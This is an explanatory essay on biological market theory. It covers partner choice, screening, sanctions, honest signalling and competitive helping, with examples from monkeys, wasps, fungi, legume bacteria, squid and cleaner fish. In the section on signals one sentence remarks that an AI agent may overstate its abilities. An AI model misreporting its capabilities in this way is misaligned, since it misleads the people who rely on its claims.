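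Market theory predicts the direction of the change, but another explanation is possible. Yong reports that when the second box arrived, the team divided the apples between the two boxes. A monkey that simply groomed others in proportion to the food they had provided would also have groomed the first female less, without comparing her to anyone. The monkeys also didn't have to choose between the two providers, since they could eat from both boxes. That may be why the first female kept much of her gain, whereas in the table above a provider with an equally good rival keeps none. The experiment also had only two first providers.

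Pansini's doctoral thesis, *Comportement de coopération chez les singes vervet* (2011), varied how scarce partners were without changing the food. In each of three wild groups of vervet monkeys, he assigned two monkeys to one class and the rest to another. The feeders gave a reward only when monkeys from different classes worked them together, so every monkey in the large class needed one of the two in the small class. Friendly behaviour shifted in favour of the small class. But the monkeys also preferred partners of similar rank, and Noë, who supervised the thesis, concedes on the web page *Vervet monkeys* that the study did not go quite as planned.

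Noë suggests that monkeys haggle, which would explain how scarcity affects grooming time even though no monkey knows the number of providers or newborns the way a trader knows a market price. A grooming vervet stops now and then to see what its partner will do. If the partner presents a new part of its body, the groomer resumes about half the time, compared with a few percent of the time if the partner does nothing. A mother can ask for more grooming by shielding her baby and presenting an arm instead. If she asks for too much while other babies are available, the groomer walks off. Noë thinks that many such encounters could set a price for the whole group, though this is still a hypothesis.

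### Paper wasps with somewhere else to go

In spring, females of the paper wasp *Polistes dominula* build nests in groups, usually of fewer than ten. One becomes the dominant breeder and lays most or all of the eggs. The others, many of them unrelated to her, shorten their own lives by foraging for her young. They may do this for the chance of inheriting the nest. In older models, a helper's only alternative was to breed alone, which rarely succeeds, so the models predicted that helpers would accept poor terms.

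Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Biological markets in cooperative breeders*, tested that assumption in southern Spain. They waited until a new female had joined each of 32 nests, then removed the nest and all its other residents and released her. They later found 25 of these females on other nests. Eighteen had joined established groups, and only one had definitely started a nest alone. On average they ranked as high in the new group as joiners on undisturbed nests, and were as closely related to the dominant. These comparisons used small samples, some with only eight pairs of nests, so they could have missed moderate differences. But the females' alternatives were clearly better than breeding alone.

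The breeders had fewer alternatives. When Grinsted and Field removed the new joiners from 16 nests, some of these nests attracted others, but too few to replace those removed. A breeder that turned a helper away could not count on finding another.

*Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* (2017) reports the market experiment, in which the same researchers recorded how much helpers foraged on 43 undisturbed nests across nine subpopulations. They changed nothing in three subpopulations. In another three, they removed 50 to 75 percent of the surrounding nests with all their residents, which freed good nesting sites. In the last three, they removed up to 75 percent of the surrounding nests but released one female from each, so that helpers had possible partners as well as nesting sites.

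Helpers foraged significantly less than in the control areas only when there were both free places to build a nest and available partners. Free places alone made a small difference that could have been due to chance (P = 0.23). A place to build is apparently of little use to a wasp that would have to live there alone, so it seems to be the partners that improved the helpers' outside option.

The prediction was less strict than it looks. Grinsted and Field recognized beforehand that the released females might become new helpers for the dominants instead of partners for the existing helpers. Help would then have been more plentiful, and the existing helpers should have worked harder. Either an increase or a decrease in their work could therefore have fitted the theory, and only no change would have counted against it. The released females' later behavior supports the researchers' interpretation,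 since 18 started new nests and nine joined the nests under observation.

Grinsted and Field also considered whether helpers foraged less because fewer nests left more prey for each, but the evidence is against this. They removed about as many nests in both treatments, yet foraging differed between the two. The helpers also brought back less food, whereas easier hunting should have let them bring back the same amount with less effort. Force is harder to rule out, because wasps that received more aggression on the nest foraged more, and the data do not show whether the aggression made them work or only confirmed their rank.

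### Do plants and fungi trade on a market?

Most land plants get phosphorus from mycorrhizal fungi, which live in and around their roots and receive carbon in return. A plant usually deals with several fungi at once, and a fungus can connect several plants. Neither has a brain, but a plant could still choose among its partners by sending more carbon to the roots that receive more phosphorus.

Hammerstein and Noë describe a model that Wyatt and colleagues published in 2014, in which each trader divides what it gives among its partners in proportion to what it receives from each. For example, a plant with 20 units of carbon to give would give 12 to a fungus that supplies 6 units of phosphorus and 8 to a fungus that supplies 4. Both fungi receive 2 units of carbon for each unit of phosphorus, so the rule produces a common exchange rate.

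The rule works only if there are enough competitors. A single fungus would get all 20 units of carbon however little phosphorus it supplied, and so would have no reason to supply more than a trace. If two fungi supply 5 units each, one that adds a little more gains carbon at a rate of 1 unit per extra unit of phosphorus, half the market rate of 2. If ten fungi supply 1 unit each, it gains 1.8. The more fungi compete, the closer the reward for extra phosphorus comes to the market rate. Wyatt and colleagues likewise found that natural selection maintains the trade only when each trader has enough competitors of its own kind.

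Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for such rewards in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (2011). They traced labelled carbon from the roots of a small legume and found that more of it went to the fungal species that delivered more phosphorus. They then used divided dishes to vary what each side could supply, and found that roots sent more carbon to fungal threads with more phosphorus, while fungi sent more phosphorus to roots with more sugar. Because both sides rewarded the better supplier, neither could force the other to trade on poor terms.

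In 2019 Whiteside and colleagues tagged phosphorus with fluorescent particles to follow it through a fungal network. When they distributed the phosphorus unequally, the fungus moved some from rich patches to poor ones and passed more on to the roots overall. They compared the fungus to a trader who takes goods to places where they are scarce and sell for more.

Critics doubt that rewards of this kind are the rule. In *Mycorrhizal networks* (2012), Walder, Niemann and colleagues described growing flax and sorghum side by side, connected by the same fungi. Sorghum supplied most of the carbon, yet flax received up to 94 percent of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network delivered. If the fungi had rewarded the plant that supplied more carbon, sorghum should have received more. In 2015 Walder and van der Heijden argued that plants and fungi do not generally reward each other in proportion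 to what they receive, and that much of the exchange may be surplus resources flowing to where they are needed.

Kiers and colleagues replied in 2016 that the critics had misunderstood market theory, which does not predict that all traders get equal terms. Sorghum grew almost as well with flax beside it as without, so the carbon was perhaps worth little to it, and a trader with plenty of something can give a lot of it away at little loss. But the surplus explanation accounts for this equally well. If market theory is compatible with both proportional rewards and their absence, neither result tests it well. A better test would be to keep a plant's needs and supplies constant, change only what a rival plant offers the fungus, and see whether the first plant's terms get worse.

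Market theorists also have to show that the trade needs partner choice. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, deliberately left partner choice out of their model. The relationship could still be stable, because each partner's success affected the other's, though in some cases it died out or turned parasitic for a time. This weakens the argument that plants and fungi must discriminate between partners for the trade to last, though it doesn't undermine the evidence that they do discriminate.

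### Making a partner's alternatives worse

A trader can get better terms by improving its own outside option or by damaging its partner's. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) models organisms that reduce a partner's ability to obtain resources for itself. This makes what they offer more valuable to the partner, so they get better terms. Restricting a partner sometimes keeps cooperation going where it would otherwise collapse, and it can leave the partner better or worse off.

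Ants, which protect aphids in return for honeydew, a sugary waste, may do something similar. Noë and Hammerstein mention cases in which ants seem to prevent aphids from growing wings. Aphids that cannot fly off remain in large clusters near the ants, which can then choose among many suppliers. How ants treat their suppliers also depends on what other sugar is available. In 1954, Way reported that ants stopped guarding scale insects, which also produce honeydew, and began eating them when he offered the ants a better source of sugar.

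### Does partner choice make people fair?

People often divide things equally, which is puzzling if bargaining power determines what each side gets. Baumard, André and Sperber argued in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013) that partner choice itself explains this. In their account, people who offered less than others found no partners, people who offered more let their partners exploit them, and a sense of fairness evolved because it helped people avoid both outcomes.

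The argument depends on what people can expect if they leave. Suppose two people can make 10 together, and one of them, by chance, gets to propose how to divide it. The other can accept or leave. If leaving means getting nothing, the second person should accept almost any offer.

Now suppose that someone who leaves loses s in searching but finds a new partner, and is then equally likely to be the proposer or the responder. If proposers usually keep p, the person who leaves can expect the average of p and 10 − p, minus s. That average is always 5, so nobody should accept less than 5 − s, and a proposer can keep at most 5 + s. When s is small, the two end up with nearly equal shares even if neither cares about equality.

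How much proposers can keep depends on how likely someone who leaves is to be the proposer next time. If that probability is q, the same calculation shows that proposers can keep up to 5 + s/(2q). With s = 1, that is 6 if q is one half, 7 if it is one quarter and the whole 10 if it is one tenth. Someone who will always be a responder gains nothing by leaving, because the next proposer has no reason to offer more than this one. Such a person instead needs proposers to compete openly by advertising their offers.

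The main objection is that people's alternatives are often unequal. Suppose two people can make 10 together, but alone one could make 4 and the other nothing. The first will not accept less than 4, and dividing the gain from cooperation equally gives them 7 and 3. Debove, André and Baumard, who support the theory, combined an experiment, simulations and a mathematical model in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015), and concluded that partner choice leads to equal division only when outside options are equal. They noted that in earlier experiments, people competing to be chosen had become either too generous or too selfish for the results to count as fair.

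In another article that year, the same three researchers separated the effect of outside options from that of strength. In their simulated population, strong individuals could have imposed bad terms on weak ones, but the two sides still shared equally because weak individuals could find other partners. So unequal power need not lead to unequal shares, provided it does not affect how easily each side can replace the other.

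The theory therefore has to assume that most people had roughly equal alternatives while a sense of fairness was evolving. Debove and colleagues think they did, but there is little direct evidence of what it was like to look for a new hunting partner a hundred thousand years ago. A person who was often the only skilled healer in a camp would have been in the position of the first vervet female. It is also unclear why people keep to equal shares when their alternatives are plainly unequal. They may be applying a rule that worked on average, much as participants in the experiments on changing partners seemed to bring habits from outside the laboratory.

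### What a textbook market has that a biological one lacks

The standard textbook model of a market goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. In it, traders make contracts that cover everything they care about, enforcement is free, and the price moves until supply equals demand. Hammerstein and Noë consider this model largely irrelevant to biology, and point out that economists have mostly moved beyond it too.

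Other organisms have no courts to enforce a trade, so it can last only if each side does better by keeping to it than by breaking it. Many trades that would benefit both sides therefore never happen. Sometimes anatomy makes cheating difficult, as when a bumblebee can hardly reach a flower's nectar without picking up pollen. Without such a physical constraint, a chooser has to detect bad service or forgo the trade.

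The price does not necessarily balance supply and demand, because the number of traders depends on many things besides the trade. A drought may kill one species of plant, for example, but its pollinators will probably move to another before they starve. Most biological markets also lack money. Grooming comes closest, since monkeys exchange it for food, support and access to infants, but they cannot save it.

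Searching for a new partner takes time and energy and can expose an animal to predators, so two partners may stay together even when better ones exist. Human traders also often stay with a partner for reasons other than price. Noë mentions shops where regular customers would think it wrong to buy elsewhere and the owners would think it wrong to overcharge them.

Many biological markets are small, which gives individual traders more influence over the price than they would have in a textbook market. A market may also be too small to survive. Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, modelled plants that do better trading with fungi than on their own only if enough other plants also trade. Plants can therefore abandon the trade even though none has been cheated and all would be better off if it continued. If only a few then resume trading, they are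 too few to benefit from it.

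## How choosers tell good partners from bad

Competition among candidates improves only what choosers can detect. Male fruit flies, for example, have a toxic protein in their semen that shortens the female's life but changes her reproduction so that the male sires more of her offspring. Hammerstein and Noë point out that females could in principle force males to become less toxic, but only if they could test the semen before mating. Since they can't, a less toxic male finds mates no more easily than other males, and sires fewer young with each.

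The toxicity is a hidden quality, a feature of a candidate that matters to the chooser but that the chooser cannot see when choosing. Hidden quality can also drive good candidates away. Suppose half of all candidates provide a service worth 10 to a chooser, half provide one worth 2, and choosers cannot tell them apart. A candidate picked at random is worth 6 on average, so no chooser will give more than 6 in return. If good candidates need 7 to break even, they withdraw. Choosers who realize this will then give no more than 2. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

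A chooser may not know what a candidate is like, which economists call adverse selection, or may not see what its partner does, which they call moral hazard. A test at the start can reveal ability, but it doesn't stop an able partner from slacking later. Checking a partner's results deals with slacking and also exposes partners that were never able, though only after the chooser has invested in them.

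### Root bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen

Legumes such as soybeans get nitrogen from soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in small swellings on the roots called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into compounds the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with food and oxygen. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to grow. Several strains usually live on the same plant, so a strain that fixes little nitrogen still benefits when the others keep the plant healthy. Legumes cannot consistently recognize such strains and keep them out.

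In 2003 Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans respond when bacteria already inside them fix little nitrogen. Good and bad strains may differ in many ways, so they used a normally helpful strain and kept it from fixing much nitrogen by replacing the air around the nodules with argon and oxygen containing only a trace of nitrogen. They estimated that this would reduce fixation to about 1 percent of normal. They treated whole plants, half of a plant's roots, and single nodules this way, and compared each with nodules in ordinary air.

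Bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. Within two days, their nodules had become less permeable to oxygen and contained less of it. This suggests that the plant was restricting oxygen. If it had been restricting sugar instead, the bacteria would have used less oxygen and the level would have risen. A shortage of nitrogen alone probably doesn't explain the slower reproduction, because the researchers estimated that even 1 percent of normal fixation would have given the bacteria enough nitrogen to quadruple their numbers in the ten days of the single-nodule experiment.

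A soybean can therefore discriminate without recognizing any strain, as long as it responds to each nodule separately. But two strains sometimes share a nodule, and a strain that fixes little nitrogen may then benefit from the nitrogen the other fixes. In 2003, nobody knew how often this happens in the field. Shared nodules may help explain why strains that fix little or no nitrogen are still common in some soils. Because these strains persist, soybeans still encounter both good and bad partners, which keeps choosiness worthwhile.

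### Sanction or automatic response?

Yucca plants depend on yucca moths for pollination. The moth lays her eggs in the flowers she pollinates, and her larvae eat some of the seeds. More eggs mean more larvae for the moth but fewer seeds for the plant. Yuccas drop flowers that received too many eggs or too little pollen. Because the plant also loses any seeds those flowers would have produced, biologists who study yuccas tended to see dropping them as punishment.

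Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?*, challenged the view that yuccas and legumes have evolved to punish cheats. They used the economic theory of employment contracts to distinguish two explanations. Under host sanctions, the host (the larger partner) has evolved to punish cheats, at some loss to itself. Under partner fidelity feedback, a cheat harms itself because a weakened host, or a damaged part of one, has less to give back. In their model, host sanctions were unlikely to evolve where none existed before.

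Hammerstein and Noë see the same difficulty with the yucca. The first plants to drop overloaded flowers would not have benefited from any effect on the evolution of moths. They think the plants probably already had a general way of cutting off supplies to damaged flowers and fruit, which then happened to penalize moths that laid too many eggs.

If that is right, yuccas should respond to damage whatever causes it. Denim and Tweed's *What keeps mutualists honest* (2010), a blog post by a biologist who works on yuccas, explains that they drop flowers with damaged ovules, the parts that become seeds, whether or not the flowers contain moth eggs. Similarly, acacias that house ants kill off branches that have lost many leaves. This hurts ants that failed to defend the branches, but acacias without ants do it too. Legumes shut down nodules that are still fixing nitrogen if they can get it more easily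 from the soil. Weyl, an economist, said in the Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) that his team had proved the sanction theory wrong "by trying to prove it right".

Kiers and colleagues replied that the host distributes resources efficiently among partners of different usefulness, and affects the partners only as a side effect. A plant that sends more to its best nodules gets more nitrogen in return, so it benefits at once, even if this doesn't change how the bacteria evolve. *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, by West, Kiers and colleagues, had already shown in a model that such sanctions benefit the plant that applies them.

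The soybean experiment also counts against a very simple automatic response, in which the plants just react to a general shortage of nitrogen. Such a shortage normally makes a legume's nodules more permeable to oxygen, but the failing nodules became less permeable.

In *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), Weyl and his co-authors agree that hosts distribute resources efficiently, but they call this feedback and reserve the word "sanction" for a host that is committed to punishing cheats. They also question whether the soybeans in the experiment were responding to the bacteria's failure to supply nitrogen. If soybeans can sense how much nitrogen gas surrounds their roots, they may have been responding to the altered air instead.

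Much of this dispute is about what "sanction" means. If it means any cut in the reward to a partner that delivers little, then both soybeans and yuccas apply sanctions, and a slacking partner does worse whatever the response is called. But the origin of the response affects which partners it penalizes. A plant that responds to damage will also drop a flower used by a careful moth if something else has injured the flower, and it will not penalize cheating that causes no damage. One advantage of an automatic response over deliberate punishment is that the host has no reason to hold back when it is time to act.

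### How a squid screens its bacteria

The Hawaiian bobtail squid tests its bacterial partners before it lets them in. The squid houses and feeds bacteria called *Vibrio fischeri* in an organ where they produce light. This light shines from the squid's underside and hides its silhouette from animals below. Each young squid has to collect its *V. fischeri* from seawater, which also contains many other kinds of bacteria.

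While the squid recruits *V. fischeri*, it protects the entrances with antibacterial defences, which *V. fischeri* appears to resist better than unwanted bacteria do. Hammerstein and Noë connect this resistance with the bacteria's light. To glow, the bacteria use an enzyme called luciferase, which also disrupts the squid's production of reactive oxygen species, chemicals that can damage cells. So the reaction that produces the light probably also helps the bacteria survive the defences. The squid also admits only a few bacteria, which makes it harder for unwanted ones to get in.

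Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues (2011), in *Let the right one in*, call the general mechanism screening, in which the chooser sets an entry condition that only good candidates find worth meeting. Suppose a place in the light organ is worth R to any bacterium, and getting past the defences takes k from one that can glow and K from one that can't. If R is more than k but less than K, only the bacteria that can glow gain by entering, so they don't have to advertise and the squid doesn't have to identify them. But if the place becomes so valuable that R exceeds K, the others will gain by entering too, so a host that offers more needs a harder test.

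Bullhorn acacias seem to screen ants through food. Their nectar contains almost no sucrose, the sugar that attracts most ants. The ants that defend the trees have lost the ability to digest sucrose, so they depend on this nectar. Archetti, Scheuring and colleagues, in *Economic game theory for mutualism and cooperation*, apply the idea to other plants that house ants, and to communities of microbes. Denim and Tweed's *Mutualist matchmaking made simple* (2011) predicts from the model that if screening is common, species should seldom need elaborate signals to find good partners. It leaves testing this prediction to future observations and experiments.

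Screening partners at entry does not guarantee that they will keep cooperating once inside. Bacteria multiply inside the squid, and a mutant that stopped glowing would save energy while the squid kept feeding it. But the squid can sense the light, and it removes *V. fischeri* that stay dark. It also expels 90 to 95 percent of the population every day, and the remaining bacteria multiply to replace them. How it singles out the dark ones is still unclear. Whistler, a researcher interviewed for BioTechniques' *Glowing squid, sticky bacteria, and the evolution of symbiosis*, says biologists do not fully understand how squid tell symbionts from other bacteria in the first place.

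### The cleaner fish and its clients

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, called clients. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report that one cleaner can have more than 2,000 interactions and eat about 1,200 parasites in a day. But cleaners prefer to eat the mucus on a client's skin, according to the 2017 review *Helping in humans and other animals*. Bshary and Grutter (2002) put anaesthetized surgeonfish without parasites into tanks with cleaners. Most of the cleaners scraped at the surgeonfish, even though they also had prawns to eat. Cleaners seem to cheat, by eating mucus, when a client cannot react.

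On the reef, a client jolts when a cleaner bites it, so researchers can count bites by counting jolts. Clients with fewer parasites jolt more, which suggests that removing parasites does not cause the jolts.

Each cleaner stays in a small area called a cleaning station. Some clients, known as residents, live in territories that contain only one station. Others, known as choosy clients, range more widely and can visit several. When a resident and a choosy client invited inspection at the same time, the cleaner went to the choosy client first in 65 of 66 cases. A choosy client that a cleaner ignores usually goes to another station next time, whereas a resident has to return to the same one.

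To test whether cleaners serve choosy clients first even when those clients don't carry more food, Bshary and Grutter gave cleaners in tanks two plates with equal amounts of shrimp. They withdrew the "choosy" plate as soon as the cleaner began to eat from the other one, just as a choosy client swims off. If the cleaner ate from the "choosy" plate first, the second plate stayed in place, like a resident that waits. Within 20 trials the typical cleaner went to the "choosy" plate first about 80 percent of the time.

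The two kinds of client also react differently to bites. Bshary and Schäffer (2002) followed long-nosed parrotfish, which are choosy clients. The parrotfish returned to the same station 65 percent of the time after a visit without conflict, but went to a different one about 90 percent of the time if the cleaner had bitten them.

Resident clients can't leave for another cleaner, so they often chase the one that bit them. Chasing nearly always ends the session, which is a loss for both fish. But when the same client returned a few minutes later, the cleaner usually didn't bite at all, compared with an average of about five jolts per 100 seconds. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, defines punishment as accepting a temporary loss to inflict one on a cheat, which then cooperates better with the punisher. Chasing fits that definition. People, too, have less reason to punish a bad partner when they can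 leave.

Market theory predicts that residents should be bitten more, because they have nowhere else to go. On average they did jolt more than choosy clients. But larger residents jolted less than smaller ones, and when Bshary compared species of similar size, he found no significant difference between residents and choosy clients. Hammerstein and Noë later wrote that residents get worse service. Residents do wait longer, but the comparison by size doesn't show that they are bitten more. Chasing the cleaner seems to deter biting about as well as leaving does. The threat of being eaten works better than either, since clients that could eat the cleaner hardly ever jolted.

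Being able to leave also changes how relationships begin. Bshary moved cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast, where the clients probably didn't know them. Choosy clients treated the newcomers normally from the start, but residents often fled from them or chased them without provocation. At first the newcomers did not bite residents, and in about 80 percent of encounters they did nothing but stroke the residents with their fins, which kept the cleaners from eating. Residents may have chased the newcomers to show that they would punish bites. Choosy clients have less need to do this because they can leave.

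### What bystanders learn

Clients can also learn from watching. In the field, clients that had apparently just seen a cleaner finish peacefully with another client almost always invited inspection, while those that had seen a conflict did so only about 15 percent of the time. They could judge a partner without taking a risk themselves, like the learning programs that saw each other's last move.

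Cleaners bite less when other fish are watching. In 15 of 16 client species, the client jolted less, a sign of fewer bites, when more choosy fish were nearby. With resident bystanders, this was true of 9 of 14 species, which could easily be chance. The pattern makes sense because only choosy bystanders can go to another cleaner, but the difference between the two results is only suggestive. Bshary and Noë, who took these numbers from unpublished data, wanted more evidence.

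In the tank experiments reported in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter found that client fish spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one they knew nothing about. The researchers also trained cleaners to feed from plates holding both ordinary and preferred food. The cleaners learned to avoid the preferred food more often when eating it would also drive away a second plate, which stood in for a bystander.

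Watching a cleaner helps a client only if the client can act on what it sees. Two of the choosy species sometimes visit cleaners in large schools. Fish in these schools jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds, four times as often as when they came alone. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school can't leave until the rest do, so the cleaner risks little by biting it. The school also brings more clients than the cleaner can serve at once, and high demand should lower the quality of service.

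Cleaners can also exploit the bystanders' attention. In *Biting cleaner fish use altruism to deceive image-scoring client reef fish* (2002), Bshary reported that some cleaners bit clients far more often than others, and that clients avoided these cleaners more. But the frequent biters treated their smallest clients well, stroking them without feeding. When larger fish came over to be cleaned, the cleaners bit them. The bystanders had seen the cleaner really behave well, but toward a client so small that cheating it would have yielded little food.

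Whether a client benefits from an encounter depends partly on how easily it can get away. Johnstone and Bshary (2002) modelled an encounter in which one partner can exploit the other, and the victim has some control over how long the encounter lasts. When the victim had enough control, both partners benefited even if they met only once. The less control the victim had, or the more tempting exploitation was, the more parasitic the relationship became.

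### When a signal is worth believing

When choosers can neither test nor watch candidates, they may have to rely on what the candidates communicate about themselves. The simplest message is a promise. But if promising requires no effort or sacrifice, unreliable candidates gain as much from it as reliable ones, so choosers learn to ignore promises. The same applies to an AI agent's claims about its abilities, which it may overstate. Noë regards the honesty of advertisements as a major problem in both human and biological markets.

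A signal can be informative if it is harder for poor candidates to produce. Suppose a good candidate and a poor one want the same place, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and the chooser can't tell them apart. Each can make a display of any size, and each unit of display reduces the good candidate's net gain by 1 and the poor one's by 2. The poor candidate would lose by making a display of more than 5 units, even if it got the place. If the chooser insists on slightly more than 5 units, only the good candidate will meet the standard.

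A display that took 1 per unit from both candidates would not have this effect, because the poor one could match anything up to 10 units and the chooser would learn nothing. The good candidate must be able to produce the extra display with less sacrifice, which Hammerstein and Noë compare to the comparative advantage one country has over another in making a product. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals can be honest because they are a burden to produce, an idea biologists call the handicap principle. Michael Spence had published a similar theory two years earlier to explain why job applicants might get an education even if it taught them nothing useful.

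In this example, only the chooser gains from the signal, because it now always gets a good partner. The good candidate nets slightly less than 5, about what it could expect when the chooser picked at random. The poor candidate loses the 5 it could expect from a random pick.

A signal can also work when everyone gives up the same amount to send it, if cheats gain less from being accepted. With the payoffs used earlier, a defector gets 4 from a cooperator and then loses the partner, while a cooperator in a lasting pair gets 12 over four rounds. If each had to give up 6 as an opening gift, the cooperator would still net 6, but the defector would lose 2 and have to give another gift to the next partner.

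Honest candidates don't always have to give something up to be believed. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, note that in later theory, honesty depends on what a cheat would lose by lying, and honest candidates need not waste anything. Suppose a place is worth 10, and a liar has a 60 percent chance of being found out and losing 20. The expected loss from lying is 12, more than the place is worth, so the promise can be believable even though those who keep it lose nothing by making it.

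The simulations by Abolhasani and colleagues show what happens without such a difference between honest and dishonest senders. Agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma could send any of 100 signals, none of which had a meaning at the start. A given signal reduced every sender's payoff by the same amount. A signal spread if other agents happened to cooperate with those who sent it, even if it reduced the sender's payoff a lot. Defectors could send it as easily as cooperators, so they exploited it and it soon lost its effect. Some cooperation survived because new signals kept replacing old ones, but defection remained more common.

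Choosers can sometimes select partners by a visible feature that makes cheating harder, which is safer than relying on a signal of good intentions. Male lazuli buntings that hold good territories let some young males settle next to them, and then mate with the young males' partners as well as their own. A young male could do the same to the owner, so owners accept only the dullest-looking ones. Dull males may want to cheat as much as bright ones do, but they have less chance of succeeding because the owners' partners are unlikely to find them attractive.

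### Helping without checking the price

People often value a friend who agrees to help before asking how much trouble it will be. Someone who asks first and then helps has shown only that they will help when it is that much trouble, and a chooser also wants to know whether they would help when it is much more.

Suppose that helping usually takes 1 unit from the helper, but 20 units on one occasion in ten. An opportunist who checks first and helps only when it takes 1 loses 0.9 units per occasion on average. An opportunist who agrees without checking loses 2.9. Not checking therefore takes an extra 2 units per occasion from an opportunist, but nothing extra from someone who would have helped either way. Agreeing without checking can separate the two for the same reason a display can, provided that the opportunist loses more by pretending than it gains from the chooser's trust. An opportunist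 who has to pretend only once before a very profitable betrayal may still gain by it.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this idea with people in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one experiment, participants could find out exactly how much helping someone would cost them before they decided whether to help. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Participants more often helped without checking the cost, or without taking long to decide, when others would learn how they had made the decision. Observers trusted these helpers more than those who helped after calculating, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

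People calculated less when others could observe whether they were calculating, so some of them must have held back for show. Their behaviour was still informative despite this pretence. But these were short games with small stakes, so they don't show how reliable the signal would be if a single act of apparent generosity could win someone a job or a marriage.

### When choosers reward only what they can measure

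Even an accurate measure can mislead if it covers only part of what the chooser wants. Economists study this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose actions it cannot fully control. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an agent has several tasks, a strong reward for a task the principal can measure may draw effort away from tasks it cannot measure.

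Suppose a worker will work eight hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are split between two tasks. The value of the work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so the employer needs both done. If the employer asks for four hours on each, the worker has no reason to refuse, and the value is 16.

Now the employer offers a bonus for each hour's output on the first task, because that is the only output it can measure. The worker loses a bonus for every hour spent on the second task, so he spends all eight hours on the first, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus might persuade him to stay for ten hours, but the value would still be zero.

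When an agent has an essential task that the principal cannot measure, and it competes for time with one that the principal can measure, it may be best to offer no bonus at all. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even though they could measure some of the output. One of their examples was schoolteachers, who may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' test scores, because the tests don't measure those qualities. Another remedy is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that strong rewards for the measured work don't lead anyone to neglect the unmeasured work.

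The result depends on the worker being willing to do some work without a bonus. A worker who would do nothing for a fixed wage has no effort to divert, so the employer may get more by offering a bonus.

Partner choice can give candidates an especially strong reason to neglect whatever the choosers' score leaves out, because the reward is often all or nothing. If choosers always take the candidate with the highest score, a small improvement in score can decide whether a candidate gets a partner at all. A chooser could weaken this incentive by setting a minimum score and picking at random among those who reach it. Candidates would then gain nothing from exceeding the minimum and could put their remaining effort into other things, although they would get no extra reward for doing so.

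Strong rewards do less harm when the task a chooser measures and the one it can't see depend on the same work. A cleaner fish can stroke a small fish and then bite a large one, so its good treatment of the small fish doesn't reliably show how it will treat the large one. The squid has a better test, because its bacteria produce light with the same enzyme that seems to help them get past its defences.

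## Competing to be chosen: generosity as a bid

When choosers compare candidates by their generosity, each candidate has a reason to give more than its rivals. In 1998 the biologist Gilbert Roberts named this competitive altruism. Hammerstein and Noë describe it as a contest to be the "best Samaritan", since being a good one may not be enough to be chosen.

Some biologists use the word altruism only for help that leaves the helper worse off over its whole life. Competitive altruists expect to gain in the end, so later writers often speak of competitive helping or reputation-based partner choice instead. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, describe a two-stage process in which individuals first help others where potential partners can see them, then choose whom to deal with. A helper that loses in the first stage can still gain overall if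 its reputation wins it a good enough partner in the second.

### How high the bids can go

Suppose two people want the same partner, and the partnership is worth 10 to whoever gets it. Each can first give something away in public, and the partner picks the one who gives more. Neither gets their gift back.

If both candidates give 3, each has an even chance of winning a partnership worth 10, and nets 2 on average. A candidate who gives 4 instead is certain to win and nets 6, so the rival has a reason to give 5. If both give 8, each loses 3 on average, but either could still net 1 by giving 9. At that point a candidate may do better to give nothing, and once one drops out, the other needs to give only a tiny amount. The two would therefore not settle on any fixed amount.

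The competition can be stable if both candidates choose their gifts unpredictably. If a rival is equally likely to give any amount from 0 to 10, a gift of x wins with probability x/10. Winning is worth 10, so the gift returns x on average, exactly what the giver gave up. Every amount up to 10 then does equally well, and neither candidate gains by changing. Each gives 5 on average, so together they give away 10, the whole value of the partnership. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losing bidder also gives up its bid.

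Reciprocity would not produce gifts like these. A person who expects a favour in return should give no more than the recipient is likely to return. When the gift is a bid for a partnership, the giver should give no more than the partnership is worth, but that can make sense even if the recipient returns nothing.

The bidding stops earlier when the candidates differ in how much they can give. If one can give at most 4, the other wins by giving slightly more than 4, even if they could give much more.

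### Repaying a helper or picking one

The better-known explanation of why people care about being seen to help is indirect reciprocity, in which observers help those who have helped others. Suppose the helper loses 1 unit and the person helped gains 3. Anna helps Ben, and Cara, who saw it, later helps Anna. Anna gains 2 overall, but Cara has lost 1 by returning a favour she never received, and the theory has to explain why she would do that.

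The usual answer is that Cara has her own reputation to protect. Under a rule called image scoring, a person's score rises when they help and drops when they refuse, and people help those with high scores. But refusing to help a defector lowers a person's score as much as refusing to help anyone else. People who want to protect their scores should therefore help everybody, including defectors, and cooperation can then collapse. Theorists have repaired the rule by excusing justified refusals, which works only if observers know why someone refused. According to Roberts and colleagues, experiments disagree on whether people take the reason for a refusal into account.

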